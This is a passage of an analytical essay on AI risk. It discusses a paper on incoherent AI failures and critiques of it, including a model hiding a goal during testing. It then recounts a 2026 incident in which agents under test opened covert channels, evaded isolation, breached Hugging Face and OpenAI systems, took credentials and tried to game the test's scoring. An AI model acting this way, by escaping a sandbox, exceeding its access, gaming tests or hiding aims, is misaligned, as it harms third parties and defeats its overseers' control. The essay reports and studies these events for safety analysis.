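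Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for systems trained towards a badly chosen goal, where they worry that bias, or consistent error, would come to dominate as the systems improve. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developer did not intend.

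### Criticisms of the study

RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper came out, objects that incoherence in the paper's sense measures a share of the error, not its amount. In the scoring used above, an agent with the same success rate on every task has an incoherence equal to that success rate, so one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is 99 per cent incoherent. Few people would call such an agent a hot mess, and it might be very good at carrying out a harmful plan.

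Difficulty alone need not produce the finding about long tasks, which another reader thought was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes. Under this scoring, an agent that finds all tasks equally hard becomes less incoherent as they get harder, because its success rate falls.

RobertM also argued that in the experiments on size, incoherence mostly fell or stayed the same. In a reply to the post, one of the researchers pointed to the survey and the artificial task, both of which linked greater intelligence or size to more incoherence. The survey asked people to rank AI models, people, animals and organisations, so it recorded opinions. The artificial task used small networks built for the purpose. Only the tests of language models bear directly on the systems people use, and their results were mixed.

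A more serious disagreement concerns deception. RobertM wrote that the paper assumes away a system that behaves well during testing and pursues a different aim afterwards. The researcher replied that such a system would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias by definition. That is right, but the bias would show up in the data only if the tests included a situation where the system acted on its hidden aim. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to hidden objectives.

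The researchers agreed with critics that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the blog post accompanying the paper overstated some implications, and they revised the post. They still defend the paper's findings and argue that measured trends will predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “hot mess” paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of a question's possible answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This difference doesn't matter for predicting whether errors on similar questions will recur, but it matters a great deal for predicting how much more capable models will fail on other work.

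### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

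OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and some credentials. They then turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of computers. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data.

The agents gained nothing from this. Most of them already had the answers they needed, but they had read a description of the test online and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this. OpenAI calls the attempt to cheat a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal an answer key. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

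Several human mistakes and decisions contributed:

- The test contained some tasks with no valid solution, which its developers had not intended. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.
- OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the stronger ones would have detected the behaviour.
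- During earlier training, OpenAI had rewarded some attempts to cheat without realising it.
- In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

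The evidence has limits. OpenAI wrote its own account, and METR did not check it. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". A reader of the report's LessWrong version wanted OpenAI to give outside investigators the kind of access the NTSB gets after a transport accident.

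There have been other incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, in some cases as far back as April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Like most incident reports, these do not show how often such failures happen.

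### Testing both cases on the breach

The breach gives some support to people who doubt that error-prone agents can carry out a grand plan. The agents interfered with one another, accepted goals from strangers and spent days on a problem that did not exist. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Neither report contains any sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake, and at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

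But the mistakes did not prevent the break-in. Agents that failed could use what others had found, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. The mistakes also did not reliably expose the agents, and defenders could use a mistake only if they understood what it meant. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, which alerted OpenAI's security staff. The staff fixed the faults they knew about, but the agents had found another way to communicate by 8 July.

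METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, fewer than 4 per cent joined the attack, and they were enough. As in the example of 700 attempts, the number matters more than the percentage, although these agents influenced one another, so their attempts were far from independent.

Hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction during the breach, so it does not closely resemble a random industrial accident. A majority vote among the agents exchanging messages might therefore have approved the attack. The agents all aimed to pass a test by any available means, which OpenAI's training had partly encouraged. Hägele and colleagues expect recurring error to matter most in such cases.

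An impossible task, a shared software service, weaker safeguards and a warning that did not reach the right people combined to cause an accident that nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen. Perrow's account fits better in that respect, but it fits less well in that the agents deliberately looked for weaknesses. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better barriers would have limited the damage, but OpenAI also has to train agents that stop when a task is impossible.

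### Whether preparation can wait

There is overwhelming evidence that machines are not flawless, but it does not establish that catastrophe is not near or that preparation can wait. People who call fears about AI premature often treat these three claims as one.

Whether catastrophe is near depends on what future systems will be able to do, what access people will give them and how well people can stop them. Errors make a system less able to finish long tasks, including long attacks. But as the 500-step example shows, a tenfold fall in the error rate can make an almost hopeless plan likely to succeed, and time horizons have been lengthening quickly. Still, taking control of a country would be much harder than breaking into a software company. The agents in July did not have to keep control once people responded, and the defenders did not know what they were dealing with. The breach is therefore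 good evidence that flawed agents can do serious damage, but weak evidence about when, or whether, they could cause a catastrophe.

Whether preparation can wait depends on how long it takes. If effective safeguards take five years to develop, and clear signs of danger appear two years before the danger itself, people who wait for the signs will be three years late, whether the danger arrives in 2030 or 2060. Even if the danger is distant, waiting is safe only if people can be confident of its date or of a long enough warning. Bostrom doubted that anyone knew the date. He wanted to start research early partly so that able people would already be working on the problem when its nature became clearer.

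Early preparation can also be wasted. Researchers may spend years on safeguards for a kind of system that nobody ends up building, and money for distant risks could have gone to present ones. This is a good argument against expensive measures that make sense only if superintelligence is close. But even if AI changes the world as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would have been worthwhile in 2026 to limit what agents can reach, give them a way to report an impossible task, and make sure that a warning in May reached the people who had to act on it in July.
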